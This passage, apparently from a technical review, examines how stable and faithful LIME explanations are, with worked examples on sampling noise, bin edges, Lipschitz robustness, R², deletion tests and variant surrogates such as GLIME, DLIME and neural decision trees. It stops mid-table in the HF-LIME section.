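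BayesLIME uses Bayesian regression to report how uncertain each coefficient is. If one word's interval runs from 0.16 to 0.24 and another's from 0.14 to 0.22, the user can see that their ranking is uncertain. The intervals are calculated from the same samples as the coefficients, so they require no extra model calls, but halving their width takes about four times as many samples. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a counterpart that doesn't require choosing a prior.

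A narrow interval shows only that the coefficient is close to the value it would converge to with more samples, and that value can still be misleading. In the "not bad" example with equal weights, the interval for "bad" would narrow around −0.05, even though deleting the word lowers the score.

### DLIME: clusters instead of random draws

DLIME removes the random draws by fitting the surrogate to a cluster of training rows. It forms the clusters by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and uses the instance's nearest neighbours to pick a cluster. Every run uses the same rows and so gives the same explanation.

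DLIME makes few model calls because it only needs outputs for existing rows and can reuse them for other instances. But Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly where the training data are sparse. A patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may have no close neighbours, and DLIME will then explain the prediction using quite different patients.

DLIME also hides some of the noise instead of removing it, because repeated runs use the same dataset. Chance partly determines which people are in the training data, and a dataset from another year might produce different clusters and coefficients.

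### GLIME: building the weights into the sampling

Instead of weighting samples by distance, GLIME draws nearby masks more often and weights all samples equally. In the version called GLIME-Binomial, each patch is switched off independently with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

For weights exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of patches switched off, this gives the same limit coefficients as LIME. No sample gets a near-zero weight, and the ridge penalty soon becomes negligible.

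Tan and colleagues report that GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25, where LIME was still unstable with 2,000. Their claim that GLIME converges exponentially faster is based on comparing two theoretical guarantees. Each guarantee gives a sufficient number of samples, not the minimum, so the comparison doesn't prove that LIME needs exponentially more. The error of both methods falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples.

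The results at different widths suggest another reason for caution. The middle columns show the paper's Jaccard indices for the top 20 patches with 1,024 samples, including those for ALIME, the variant that measures distance with an autoencoder. The last column follows from the formula for GLIME-Binomial.

| σ | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME | Chance that GLIME-Binomial switches off a patch |
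|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 | 49% |

GLIME-Binomial is almost perfectly stable at σ = 0.25, but by the printed formula it would hardly ever alter the image. With 40 patches and 1,024 samples, only about one run in 200 would contain even one altered image. If the experiment followed this formula, the runs agreed because they all used copies of the original, which provide no information about any patch. Agreement is much lower at the larger widths, where the samples do vary.

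GLIME-Gauss instead adds random noise to the original image, so users don't have to choose a replacement colour. In the same paper, the top patches in LIME's explanations differed considerably between six replacement colours. Users might prefer GLIME-Gauss's explanation, but its coefficients describe how the model responds to small changes in the image, whereas LIME's describe how it responds to the removal of a patch.

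### Green LIME: choosing the samples in advance

*Green LIME* makes fewer model calls by using optimal design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting as much information as possible from a small number of observations. The paper reports a significant reduction in computation and calls the method "green" because fewer model calls use less energy.

Designed samples can help, as a small example shows. With three parts, the masks 111, 100, 010 and 001 switch each part on twice and off twice, and every pair of parts appears once in each of its four on-off combinations. Four model calls are enough to fit an intercept and three coefficients. Four random masks might include duplicates or never switch one part off.

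Such a design is risky because it assumes the linear surrogate is correct. Suppose the model outputs 1 when parts 2 and 3 are both on, and ignores part 1. Its outputs for the four masks are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Part 1 is on in the first two masks and off in the last two, so it gets a coefficient of 0.5. Fitting the surrogate to all eight possible masks would correctly give it zero. The four-mask design returns the same wrong answer every time, and R² is 1 because the surrogate fits all four outputs perfectly. Using more masks would reveal the interaction but give up some of the savings.

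### Fixing the random seed

A user can also make LIME repeatable by fixing its random seed, so that it draws the same samples each time. This takes no extra computation, but it doesn't improve the explanation. In the example with two patches whose limit coefficients are 0.20 and 0.18, about a quarter of all seeds put the patches in the wrong order, and anyone who fixes one of those seeds will get the wrong order in every run. An analyst with a stake in the result could even try several seeds and keep the most convenient explanation.

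Fixed seeds are still useful for reproducing a result and for comparing two models or settings on identical samples, as Patel did with the age bins. Checking for noise requires different samples. Averaging ten runs of 5,000 samples gives roughly the precision of one run of 50,000, and the differences between the runs show how large the noise is. Without extra model calls, the user can also split the 5,000 stored samples and outputs into two random halves and fit a surrogate to each. Each half is about 1.4 times as noisy as the full run, so if both rank the same features in the same order, sampling noise probably didn't determine that order.

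## Different explanations for nearly identical inputs

Two loan applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars can get clearly different LIME explanations even with unlimited samples, because the coefficients LIME converges to can differ between neighbouring inputs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) separates robustness to changes in the input from robustness to changes in the model and in the explainer's settings. It calls LIME unstable "by design" because every call draws a new neighbourhood, but that explains only why runs disagree. Explanations for neighbouring inputs can also differ because of LIME's bins or the model.

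### Measuring change against change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that later studies have reused. It searches a small region around an input x for the neighbour x′ that maximises the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert \xi(x)-\xi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

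Here ξ(x) is the explanation of x as a list of coefficients, and ε is the radius of the region, which they set to 0.1. If moving an input by 0.05 moves the coefficients by 0.4, the ratio is 8. They call this a local Lipschitz estimate, because a function is Lipschitz if this ratio never exceeds some fixed number. Categories can't change by tiny amounts, so a second version for them takes the maximum over real test rows within the radius.

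They compared LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and five other methods, including saliency maps and integrated gradients. They tested only LIME and SHAP on standard tabular datasets, mostly with random forests. They also used a logistic regression on COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending) and neural networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet).

On a synthetic dataset with two columns, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a neural network. On the digits, a little random noise barely changed the network's probability for the class but dramatically changed some explanations, including LIME's. Saliency maps can also be unstable. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the saliency map look very different. Overall,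 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods that perturb the input were less stable than methods that use gradients.

Their measure probably overstates LIME's sensitivity to the input, since the paper doesn't mention fixing LIME's random seed. If two runs on the same input give explanations that differ by 0.01, that noise alone produces a ratio of 10 when the search compares inputs 0.001 apart, and the search looks for the largest ratio. The ratio also depends on units. Expressing a model's output in percent instead of as a fraction multiplies the ratio by 100, and a method that returns smaller numbers will look more stable.

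### Jumps at the edge of a bin

Garreau and von Luxburg offer another possible reason for the 2018 results on tabular data. When LIME bins the features, the limit coefficients depend only on which bins the instance falls into, so they are constant inside a bin and can jump at its edge.

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.2 points for every $1,000 of income, and nothing else about the two applicants differs. The quartiles of income are $30,000, $45,000 and $70,000, and the incomes that LIME draws have averages of $22,000, $38,000, $56,000 and $100,000 in the four bins. For this linear model, each coefficient is the slope times the difference between the two averages in the table:

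| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $44,900 | $45,100 |
| Points from income | 8.98 | 9.02 |
| Average in own bin | $38,000 | $56,000 |
| Average of the other three bins | $59,300 | $53,300 |
| LIME coefficient of income | −4.27 | 0.53 |

The model's scores for A and B differ by only 0.04 points, but in LIME's explanations income counts heavily against A and slightly in favour of B. A third applicant with an income of $69,900 would score 4.96 points higher than B but have exactly the same income coefficient.

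The Lipschitz ratio between A and B is 4.8 divided by 0.2, or 24 for each $1,000. If the two incomes were $44,990 and $45,010, it would be 240, and it grows without limit as incomes on opposite sides of the edge approach it. For two incomes in the same bin, it is zero. A test of tabular LIME can therefore return almost any value, depending on how close the search comes to an edge.

With more columns, a small change in the input is more likely to move at least one value across a bin edge. Suppose the change moves each value past 1% of the training rows. With three quartile edges, each column has about a 3% chance of changing bins. If the columns are independent, the chance that at least one changes bins is 26% with ten columns and 60% with thirty. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins if the exact value matters, or none at all. For a smooth model, using ten bins makes each jump smaller,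 but with ten columns it raises the chance of a jump from 26% to 61%.

In an experiment on wine data, instances that fell in the same bins in every column got explanations that differed only by sampling noise. This confirms the mechanism, but it can't show how much of the 2018 instability came from bin edges. SHAP was also unstable, though it doesn't bin its inputs, and images have no bins. For the digit images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute the instability to LIME's use of superpixels. Noise can shift the borders of these patches, so LIME may divide two nearly identical pictures into different parts.

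### When a faithful explanation should change

The main reply to these findings is that the model itself may change sharply between the two inputs. The model from Amoukou and Brunel that switches between two pairs of columns is a clear case:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

When x₆ changes from −0.01 to 0.01, a faithful explanation must replace columns 1 and 2 with columns 3 and 4. An explainer that returned nearly the same explanation for both inputs would be stable but would be wrong about at least one of them.

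The output can stay the same across the switch. If x₁ to x₄ are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the output is 0.3 on both sides. This weakens the common argument that an explanation must be at fault if it changes while the prediction stays the same. In the digit test, the steady probability shows that the network reached the same answer, but it might have used different pixels to do so.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this objection and answer that whether it holds depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer looking for a fault needs to see everything that influenced the output, including erratic influences. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that hold throughout a neighbourhood. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation should be even more stable than the model. This second aim is reasonable, but an explanation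 more stable than the model no longer describes exactly what the model did with a particular input.

LIME's explanation can also change too little when the model's behavior changes. In the simulation by Amoukou and Brunel, each column is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so zero is a quartile edge. With the library's default bins and kernel width for six columns, the formulas of Garreau and von Luxburg give the two active columns 52% of the coefficients they would have if the model always used them, and the two inactive columns 48%. Crossing zero switches the model from one pair to the other but changes each percentage by only four points.

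Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME on this model. LIME's top two columns (leaving out x₆) contained 53% of the truly active ones, compared with 40% expected from guessing and 50% for LOCO, a global method that gives every instance the same ranking.

### Separating the model's roughness from LIME's

A test has to rule out sampling noise before a difference between explanations can be attributed to either the model or the explainer. One way is to count only differences larger than those between repeated runs on the original input.

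The next step is to measure how the model's own behaviour differs between the two inputs, which takes more than comparing its two predictions. A user can replace one column at a time with the same fixed value in both inputs and compare the effects. For the two loan applicants, replacing either income with $60,000 raises the score by about 3 points (3.02 for A and 2.98 for B). The model treats them almost identically, so the jump of 4.8 in the coefficient comes from LIME. For the model with the switch, replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 0.5 on one side of the threshold and has no effect on the other, so the change comes from the model. With ten columns, the comparison takes 22 model calls, including the two original predictions. It can miss interactions that appear only when several columns change together.

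Researchers can also test explanations on models whose behaviour they already know. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used logistic regression and naive Bayes to compare LIME with SHAP and a third method, LPI. Averaged over the datasets, LIME seemed the least robust of the three. SHAP did best on the Lipschitz measure, and LPI did best on two measures based on the five most important features. But LIME's explanations were the closest to the known explanations.

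### When robustness can be proved

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that Continuous LIME, a simplified LIME for numeric columns, is robust to small input changes when it has enough samples. Continuous LIME uses no bins, proximity weights or penalty. It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and fits an ordinary linear model to them.

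With unlimited samples, each coefficient equals the model's slope in that column averaged over the bell curve. Two nearby instances have bell curves that almost coincide, so their averages must be close. The theorem states that the Lipschitz ratio can't exceed

$$\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where ∇f_max is the steepest slope of the model anywhere. A steeper model or a narrower bell curve weakens the guarantee. The number of columns doesn't appear in it.

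Robustness of this kind can hide a real change in the model. Take a model with one column that outputs the absolute value of x, so its slope is −1 below zero and 1 above. For instances at −0.1 and 0.1, the limit coefficients are:

| σ | Coefficient at −0.1 | Coefficient at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | −0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

With the wide bell curve, LIME gives nearly identical explanations for the two instances, but neither is close to the model's slope at its instance. The explanations from the narrow curve are faithful but differ sharply from one instance to the other.

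This example also suggests that the printed constant is too small. At σ = 1 the theorem's bound on the difference between the two coefficients is 0.10, but the actual difference is 0.16, and it would still exceed the bound if the corner at zero were slightly rounded off. The formula works if slopes never change sign, and doubling it covers the other cases. The main conclusion still holds, since the explanation can't jump under the doubled bound either.

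The paper tested the result on small neural networks for simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping. For each test instance, it generated ten neighbours with a standard deviation of 0.1 per column and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of these largest changes approached zero on all three datasets as the number of samples grew. In the bankruptcy data, a narrower bell curve reached robustness with fewer samples, although the theorem's guarantee is weaker there. This can happen because the guarantee covers the worst case, and these networks were probably close to linear over short distances.

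*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) defines an explainer's "astuteness" as the probability that it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. For SHAP and several other explainers, the paper proves a minimum astuteness that depends on how likely the model is to be smooth between nearby points. If one of these explainers falls below that minimum, a lack of smoothness in the model can't be the reason.

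Default tabular LIME can't have this kind of guarantee for every pair of inputs, because its coefficients jump at bin edges even when the model is linear. A user can get close to Continuous LIME by turning off binning and centring the samples on the instance.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the name "regularity" for their measure of input stability, which compares each instance's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours. They were testing their own variant, which replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. The table sets their regularity scores beside the similarity between repeated runs of ordinary LIME:

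| Dataset | LIME, repeated runs | LIME, neighbours | DLIME, neighbours | Neural decision tree, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.997 | 0.812 | 0.718 | 0.915 |
| Iris | 0.994 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.820 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.675 | 0.910 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.654 | 0.508 | 0.563 |
| Covertype | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.756 | 0.794 |
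| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.844 | 0.978 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.814 | 0.893 |

Sampling noise can't account for most of the difference between neighbours' explanations, because repeated runs on the same input agree much more closely. DLIME's repeated runs agree perfectly, yet its explanations for neighbours agree less than ordinary LIME's on all eight datasets. In DLIME, neighbours in different clusters of training rows get different surrogates, which probably causes jumps like those at bin edges.

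The neural decision tree beat ordinary LIME on four datasets and lost on the other four. On California Housing it had lower regularity (0.794 against 0.834) but fitted the model far better, with an R² of 0.960 against 0.297. Some of its extra variation may therefore be faithful. We can't tell from the scores, because the nearest neighbours in a dataset may be far apart and the model may treat them differently. The paper also proves that a single fitted tree's explanations change continuously with the input. However, LIME fits a new surrogate for every instance, and the proof doesn't cover the change from one surrogate to the next.

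*ABLE* adds a little random noise to a test instance and uses the Jaccard index to compare the five most important features before and after. The tests covered six datasets and three types of neural network, with 100 instances per dataset and ten random seeds. LIME averaged 0.878, GLIME 0.903, and the four versions of ABLE between 0.901 and 0.932. The paper claims that all four versions beat the existing methods on average, but the lowest scored slightly below GLIME.

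Individual results differ widely from these averages. For one network on Covertype, LIME scored 0.311 and GLIME 0.273, while one version of ABLE scored 1.000. LIME's surrogate had an R² of only 0.026 for that network, so its top five features may have been little better than arbitrary. The Car Evaluation dataset, by contrast, has only six columns, so any two selections of five share at least four. The index therefore can't fall below 0.67 on that dataset, and random selections would average 0.72.

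## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

A LIME explanation can be free of sampling noise and still describe the model wrongly. Researchers mainly test fidelity by measuring four things: the surrogate's weighted R², its error at the instance, the share of features known to matter that it recovers, and how the model's output changes when they delete the top-ranked features. These tests measure different properties, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

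### Weighted R²

Weighted R² compares the surrogate's errors with those of a constant guess:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. In the "not bad" example at q = 0.5, the weights add up to 2.25 and the weighted average score is 0.478. The two sums come out as follows:

| Words kept | Weight | Model | Surrogate | Weighted squared error | Weighted squared distance from 0.478 |
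|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.0060 | 0.0494 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.0121 | 0.0030 |
| bad | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.0121 | 0.0714 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.0242 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | 2.25 | | | 0.0544 | 0.1239 |

R² is therefore 1 − 0.0544/0.1239, or 0.56. That is close to the median of 0.545 that Patel found for a random forest on census data.

R² is a relative measure, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. The surrogate's typical error here (the square root of the weighted average squared error) is 0.16. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 has the same typical error if the model outputs 0 for half of the samples and 1 for the other half. If a model's output hardly changes across the samples, R² can be close to zero even though the surrogate is never off by more than 0.001. Reporting the typical error next to R² helps readers avoid assuming that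 a high R² means small errors or that a low R² means large ones.

A more serious problem is that LIME usually calculates R² on the same samples it used for the fit, which inflates the result. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating faithfulness on these perturbed samples. Even if the model's outputs were pure noise, an ordinary least-squares fit of 50 coefficients to 100 samples would have an average R² of about 0.51. With LIME's default of 1,000 samples for an image, it would be 0.05, so the bias matters mainly when the user takes fewer samples to reduce the number of model calls. Fitting the surrogate to half of the stored samples and calculating R² on the other half removes the bias without new model calls.

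Fresh samples from the same distribution still don't show how well the surrogate fits anywhere else. They can be far from the instance, or unrealistic, and a good fit to them may say little about the inputs the user cares about. The choice of neighbourhood can also produce almost any R². Suppose a model with one column outputs x², the instance is at x = 1, and LIME draws samples evenly from an interval around it, all with equal weight:

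| Distance from the instance to the edge of the interval | Slope of the best line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.38 |

The coefficient is the same in every row and equals the model's exact slope at the instance. A user who saw only the R² in the last row might reject a correct explanation. A researcher who compared two explainers, each scored on its own samples, could conclude that one was better when it had only sampled from a smaller neighbourhood.

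### The error at the instance

The library returns the surrogate's output for the instance, so comparing it with the model's output takes almost no work. In the simplified "not bad" calculation, the two differ by 0.08. With the library's default sampling, they differ by 0.39 even though weighted R² is 0.99, so the comparison reveals a failure that R² does not show.

For tabular data, the surrogate's error at the instance generally stays away from zero however many samples LIME draws, even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this in *Explaining the Explainer* for a simplified version of LIME without a ridge penalty. They ran this version 100 times on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the errors clustered around the non-zero value that the theory predicted.

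The error comes from the bins. The surrogate only receives the information that a value lies in the instance's bin, so its output reflects the average value in that bin. The formulas for linear models in Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper imply the same for the library's default weights. For the lender's model that adds one point for every year of age, the result is:

| Applicant's age | Average age in the bin | Model's points for age | Surrogate's points for age | Error |
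|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 36 | 41 | 36 | −5 |
| 43 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 5 |

The model's predictions for the two applicants differ by 2 points, and the surrogate's differ by 12. With several columns, the errors add up, and the total is zero only if they happen to cancel.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe the error at the instance as a hint about how reliable the interpretation might be, but it can mislead in both directions. In the lending example, the age coefficients correctly compare the bins even though the surrogate misses both scores by 5 points. The error can also be zero when the explanation is empty. With a very narrow kernel, the surrogate's intercept equals the model's output while the ridge penalty pushes every coefficient to zero. The test provides no information about KernelSHAP explanations, because KernelSHAP forces the surrogate to match the model at the instance and the error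 is therefore always zero.

### Recovering features that are known to matter

A researcher can check LIME's coefficients directly by explaining a model that people can already read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with sparse logistic regression and decision trees trained to classify product reviews as positive or negative. They used two datasets, one of 2,000 book reviews and one of 2,000 DVD reviews, and set aside 400 reviews from each for testing. They limited both models to at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME then listed up to ten words for each test review.

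On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered, for both models and both datasets. A greedy method did much worse on the trees. It removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes. Removing one word often has no effect on a tree's prediction, so the greedy method has little information for choosing which word to remove. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

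This is good evidence that LIME finds relevant words in simple text models, but the score leaves out several things:

- Irrelevant words cost nothing. If a model used four words in a review and LIME listed those four along with six others, it would still score 100%.
- The score ignores sizes and signs. An explanation with every sign reversed would do just as well.
- A tree also checks for words that a review doesn't contain. LIME only switches off words that are there, so it can't show that the absence of "refund" helped to make a review positive.
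- The test used 15,000 samples, three times the library's default for text, and settings that the researchers chose by cross-validation.

A test of whether LIME's coefficients are the right size must first define the right size. Suppose a logistic regression starts at log-odds of −1 and adds 3 for each of two words, both of which are in the review. Its probability is 0.99 with both words, 0.88 with one and 0.27 with neither. Each word has a weight of 3 in the model, deleting one word lowers the probability by 0.11, and LIME gives each word a coefficient of 0.36 if it weights all samples equally. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A researcher who compares LIME's coefficients with the model's weights is therefore partly testing whether LIME uses the same scale.

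Ribeiro and colleagues indirectly tested the coefficients' sizes and signs in a second experiment, which also covered complex models. They marked a random quarter of all features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing all of those features from the review changed it. A simulated user judged each prediction from its explanation by subtracting the coefficients of the untrustworthy words and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME did better than the alternatives on both datasets for all four models, which included a support vector machine and a random forest of 1,000 trees that used word embeddings.

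The comparison was harder for the greedy method and the random choice of words. Neither provides coefficients, so their simulated users distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word. With ten random words in the explanation and a quarter of all words marked untrustworthy, that happens about 94% of the time. LIME's advantage over these two methods therefore shows that having coefficients is useful, but not that the coefficients are accurate. The experiment also counted only changes in the predicted class, so a coefficient could be very wrong without affecting the result.

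*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanation methods on readable models and found that their performance depended on the model, the dataset, the instance, and how the researchers normalised the explanations and measured similarity. On Amoukou and Brunel's model, which switches between two pairs of columns, LIME did only somewhat better than guessing. So the 90% from 2016 doesn't carry over to models in which one feature determines whether others matter.

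### Deleting the top-ranked features

Most complex models have no known list of relevant features, so researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and record how far the model's output falls. A steeper fall means a better ranking.

In the "not bad" example, LIME ranks "not" first. Deleting it lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.1, and deleting "bad" instead lowers it to 0.4, so the ranking is right. The coefficients are still far off:

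| Word | LIME's coefficient | Actual fall when the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| bad | 0.07 | 0.30 |

A deletion test that uses only the order of the parts would give this explanation a perfect score. Comparing each part's coefficient with the effect of deleting that part is more informative.

Deletion also gives misleading results when parts of the input can substitute for each other. In the restaurant review, either "food" alone or "about" and "everything" together are enough for the model to accept it, so deleting the top-ranked "food" doesn't change the prediction. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that the explanation was wrong, although it lists the right three words.

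An explanation can also score well on a deletion test while missing features that the model uses. The greedy method from 2016 picks words by deleting them, which is almost the same procedure as the test, so it should score well. Yet it missed many of the words that the decision trees used. A good deletion score shows that removing the listed parts is enough to change the output, but other parts may matter just as much. The score also depends on what replaces a deleted part. If the explainer and the test both paint patches grey, and the model reacts strongly to grey, the two will agree because of the grey, even if the original content of those patches mattered little.

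### Interactions that a linear surrogate can't represent

For some models, no linear surrogate can pass these tests. The simplest case is the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two parts is present and 0 otherwise. The instance contains both parts, so the model outputs 0.

If all four masks have equal weight, the model's average output is 0.5 whether a part is on or off. The two coefficients and R² are therefore zero, even though the two parts fully determine the model's output.

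The zeros depend on how LIME samples. The first part lowers the output by 1 when the second is present and raises it by 1 when the second is absent. Its coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects:

| Samples | Coefficient of each part |
|---|---|
| Images or long texts, wide kernel | 0 |
| Each mask once, q = 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Table with four bins per column, wide kernel | 0.50 |
| Very narrow kernel, every mask available | −1 |

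The table row is the most misleading. A sampled column falls outside the instance's bin three quarters of the time, so the coefficient mostly describes what one column does when the other has changed. Both columns appear to raise the output by 0.50, but changing either of them in the instance raises the output from 0 to 1. Many users would take the R² of 0.40 to mean that the explanation is mediocre but usable. The error at the instance reveals the problem, since the surrogate's output there is 1.13 and the model's is 0.

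Adding a term for the product of the two parts solves this case, because z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ reproduces the model exactly. Shrestha and colleagues cite QLIME, a quadratic variant that uses this kind of surrogate, and note that such functions may be harder to interpret. An image with 50 patches has 1,225 pairs of patches, which is too many to show a user. Pairwise terms also miss some interactions. If a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its three parts are present and 0 otherwise, a surrogate fitted with equal weights gives every single part and every pair a coefficient of zero.

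### Artefacts on tree models

A decision tree divides the data into boxes and gives every row in a box the same output. Because limit coefficients are additive, the explanation of a tree is the sum of the explanations of its boxes. Garreau and von Luxburg used this to derive LIME's explanations of trees and found that LIME can credit a column in a region where the model's output is constant.

Take an invented tree that outputs 1 for applicants aged 30 to 42 who earn $45,000 to $70,000, and 0 for everyone else. With a wide kernel and four bins per column, where each range is exactly one bin, the limit coefficients are:

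| Applicant | Model's output | Coefficient of age | Coefficient of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35, income $60,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Age 35, income $200,000 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Age 60, income $200,000 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The second applicant's explanation ranks age first, with a positive coefficient. But nobody with an income of $200,000 gets a 1, whatever their age, so only a change in income could alter this applicant's score. The age coefficient comes from sampled rows where age is still 30 to 42 but income has dropped into the middle range.

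The proximity weights do little to prevent this, because by default they only count the columns in which a row falls outside the instance's bin. For the applicant with an income of $200,000, a row with an income of $60,000 and every other column in the same bin counts as a near neighbour. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this effect with a tree they trained on a function with one bump. For two points far from the bump, LIME still gave a high coefficient to the column in which their values matched the bump's position. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weights based on the actual values might help.

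They also expect these artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, because a row is less likely to line up with a box. But that depends on how many columns the box restricts. If the lender's tree had 18 further columns but still tested only age and income, the coefficients in the table would be the same, because LIME ignores columns the tree doesn't use. A box's coefficients get smaller as it restricts more columns, so the problem is smaller in deep trees, which restrict many columns in each box, than in shallow ones.

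A different error occurs when the model's prediction jumps within a bin. Suppose a model predicts flu for any temperature above 39, the top bin starts at 37.8, and 40% of the temperatures sampled from that bin are above 39. LIME gives temperature a coefficient of 0.40 for both a patient at 38.6 and one at 40.2, although the model predicts flu only for the second. Even a more flexible surrogate can't separate the two patients, because they have the same mask.

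### Rules and trees in place of the linear surrogate

Anchors, which LIME's inventors published in 2018, explains a prediction with an if-then rule instead of coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg describe it as another method that uses perturbed samples but gives simpler explanations. A good rule has high precision: nearly all perturbed samples that satisfy it get the same prediction as the instance. If each word in the restaurant review is kept half the time, the rules "if 'food' is present" and "if 'about' and 'everything' are present" both have a precision of 100%, while "if 'about' is present" has a precision of only 75%.

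A rule handles interactions well because it can combine several parts, but it leaves out the sizes of the effects and any evidence against the prediction. The rule about "food" also doesn't show that the review would have passed without that word. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos add that models with complex outputs can be hard to explain with such rules.

Trees can represent interactions and still give a number for every input. A two-level tree reproduces the "exactly one of two parts" model perfectly by checking the first part, then the second. The usual training procedure may fail to find that tree, because it picks one split at a time and the first split alone brings no improvement. LIMEtree (2025) is a tree-based variant of LIME. Shrestha and colleagues describe it as a regression tree with several outputs, which would let one tree explain several classes at once. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list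 it as an ensemble of trees and consider it less interpretable for that reason. The first description better fits the LIMEtree paper's title, which refers to explanations of multiple classes.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos' own variant uses a neural decision tree. It first trains an ordinary tree on the perturbed samples, then converts it into a small neural network with the same structure. A smooth function replaces each yes-or-no split, so the network treats values just above and just below a threshold almost the same. Gradient descent then adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together to bring the surrogate closer to the black-box model.

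The two researchers compared three surrogates on a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² for each dataset:

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
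| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.507 | 0.602 | 0.746 |

The gain is large on most datasets, but the linear surrogate did clearly better on Ames Housing and also beat the ordinary tree on Diabetes. On both datasets the network was probably close to linear over the sampled region, and a tree needs many steps to approximate a slope. Scoring surrogates on the samples used to fit them also favors flexible ones, and the description of the R² measure doesn't mention separate test samples.

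Run-to-run stability fell, most of all on Digits, where it dropped from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that more variation between runs can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. A user benefits from this only by running LIME several times and scoring each surrogate on fresh samples.

The paper also describes the neural tree as readable because a user can follow the path from the root to a leaf. With smooth splits, though, an input partly follows every branch. In the paper's formal description, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a hard split outputs −1 or 1. At the smoothness used in the experiments, a value 0.5 above the threshold would give only 0.46. The path a user reads therefore approximates the surrogate, which itself approximates the model. The R² scores apply to the smooth surrogate, not to the rules read from it.

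### Curves

HF-LIME, the method of Shrestha and colleagues, adds up contributions as LIME does, but the contributions don't have to be linear. Its surrogate is made of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a point and rise in a straight line on the other. For example, a hinge that rises to the right of zero and one that rises to the left add up to the absolute value of x, which a single straight line can be useless for approximating. Products of hinges represent interactions. HF-LIME uses actual values instead of bins and samples from a ball around the instance.

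Because HF-LIME takes its sampling from LEMON, which has a linear surrogate, comparing those two shows what the bends contribute. The table averages the published typical errors over the five datasets, at LIME's default kernel width:

| Black-box model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
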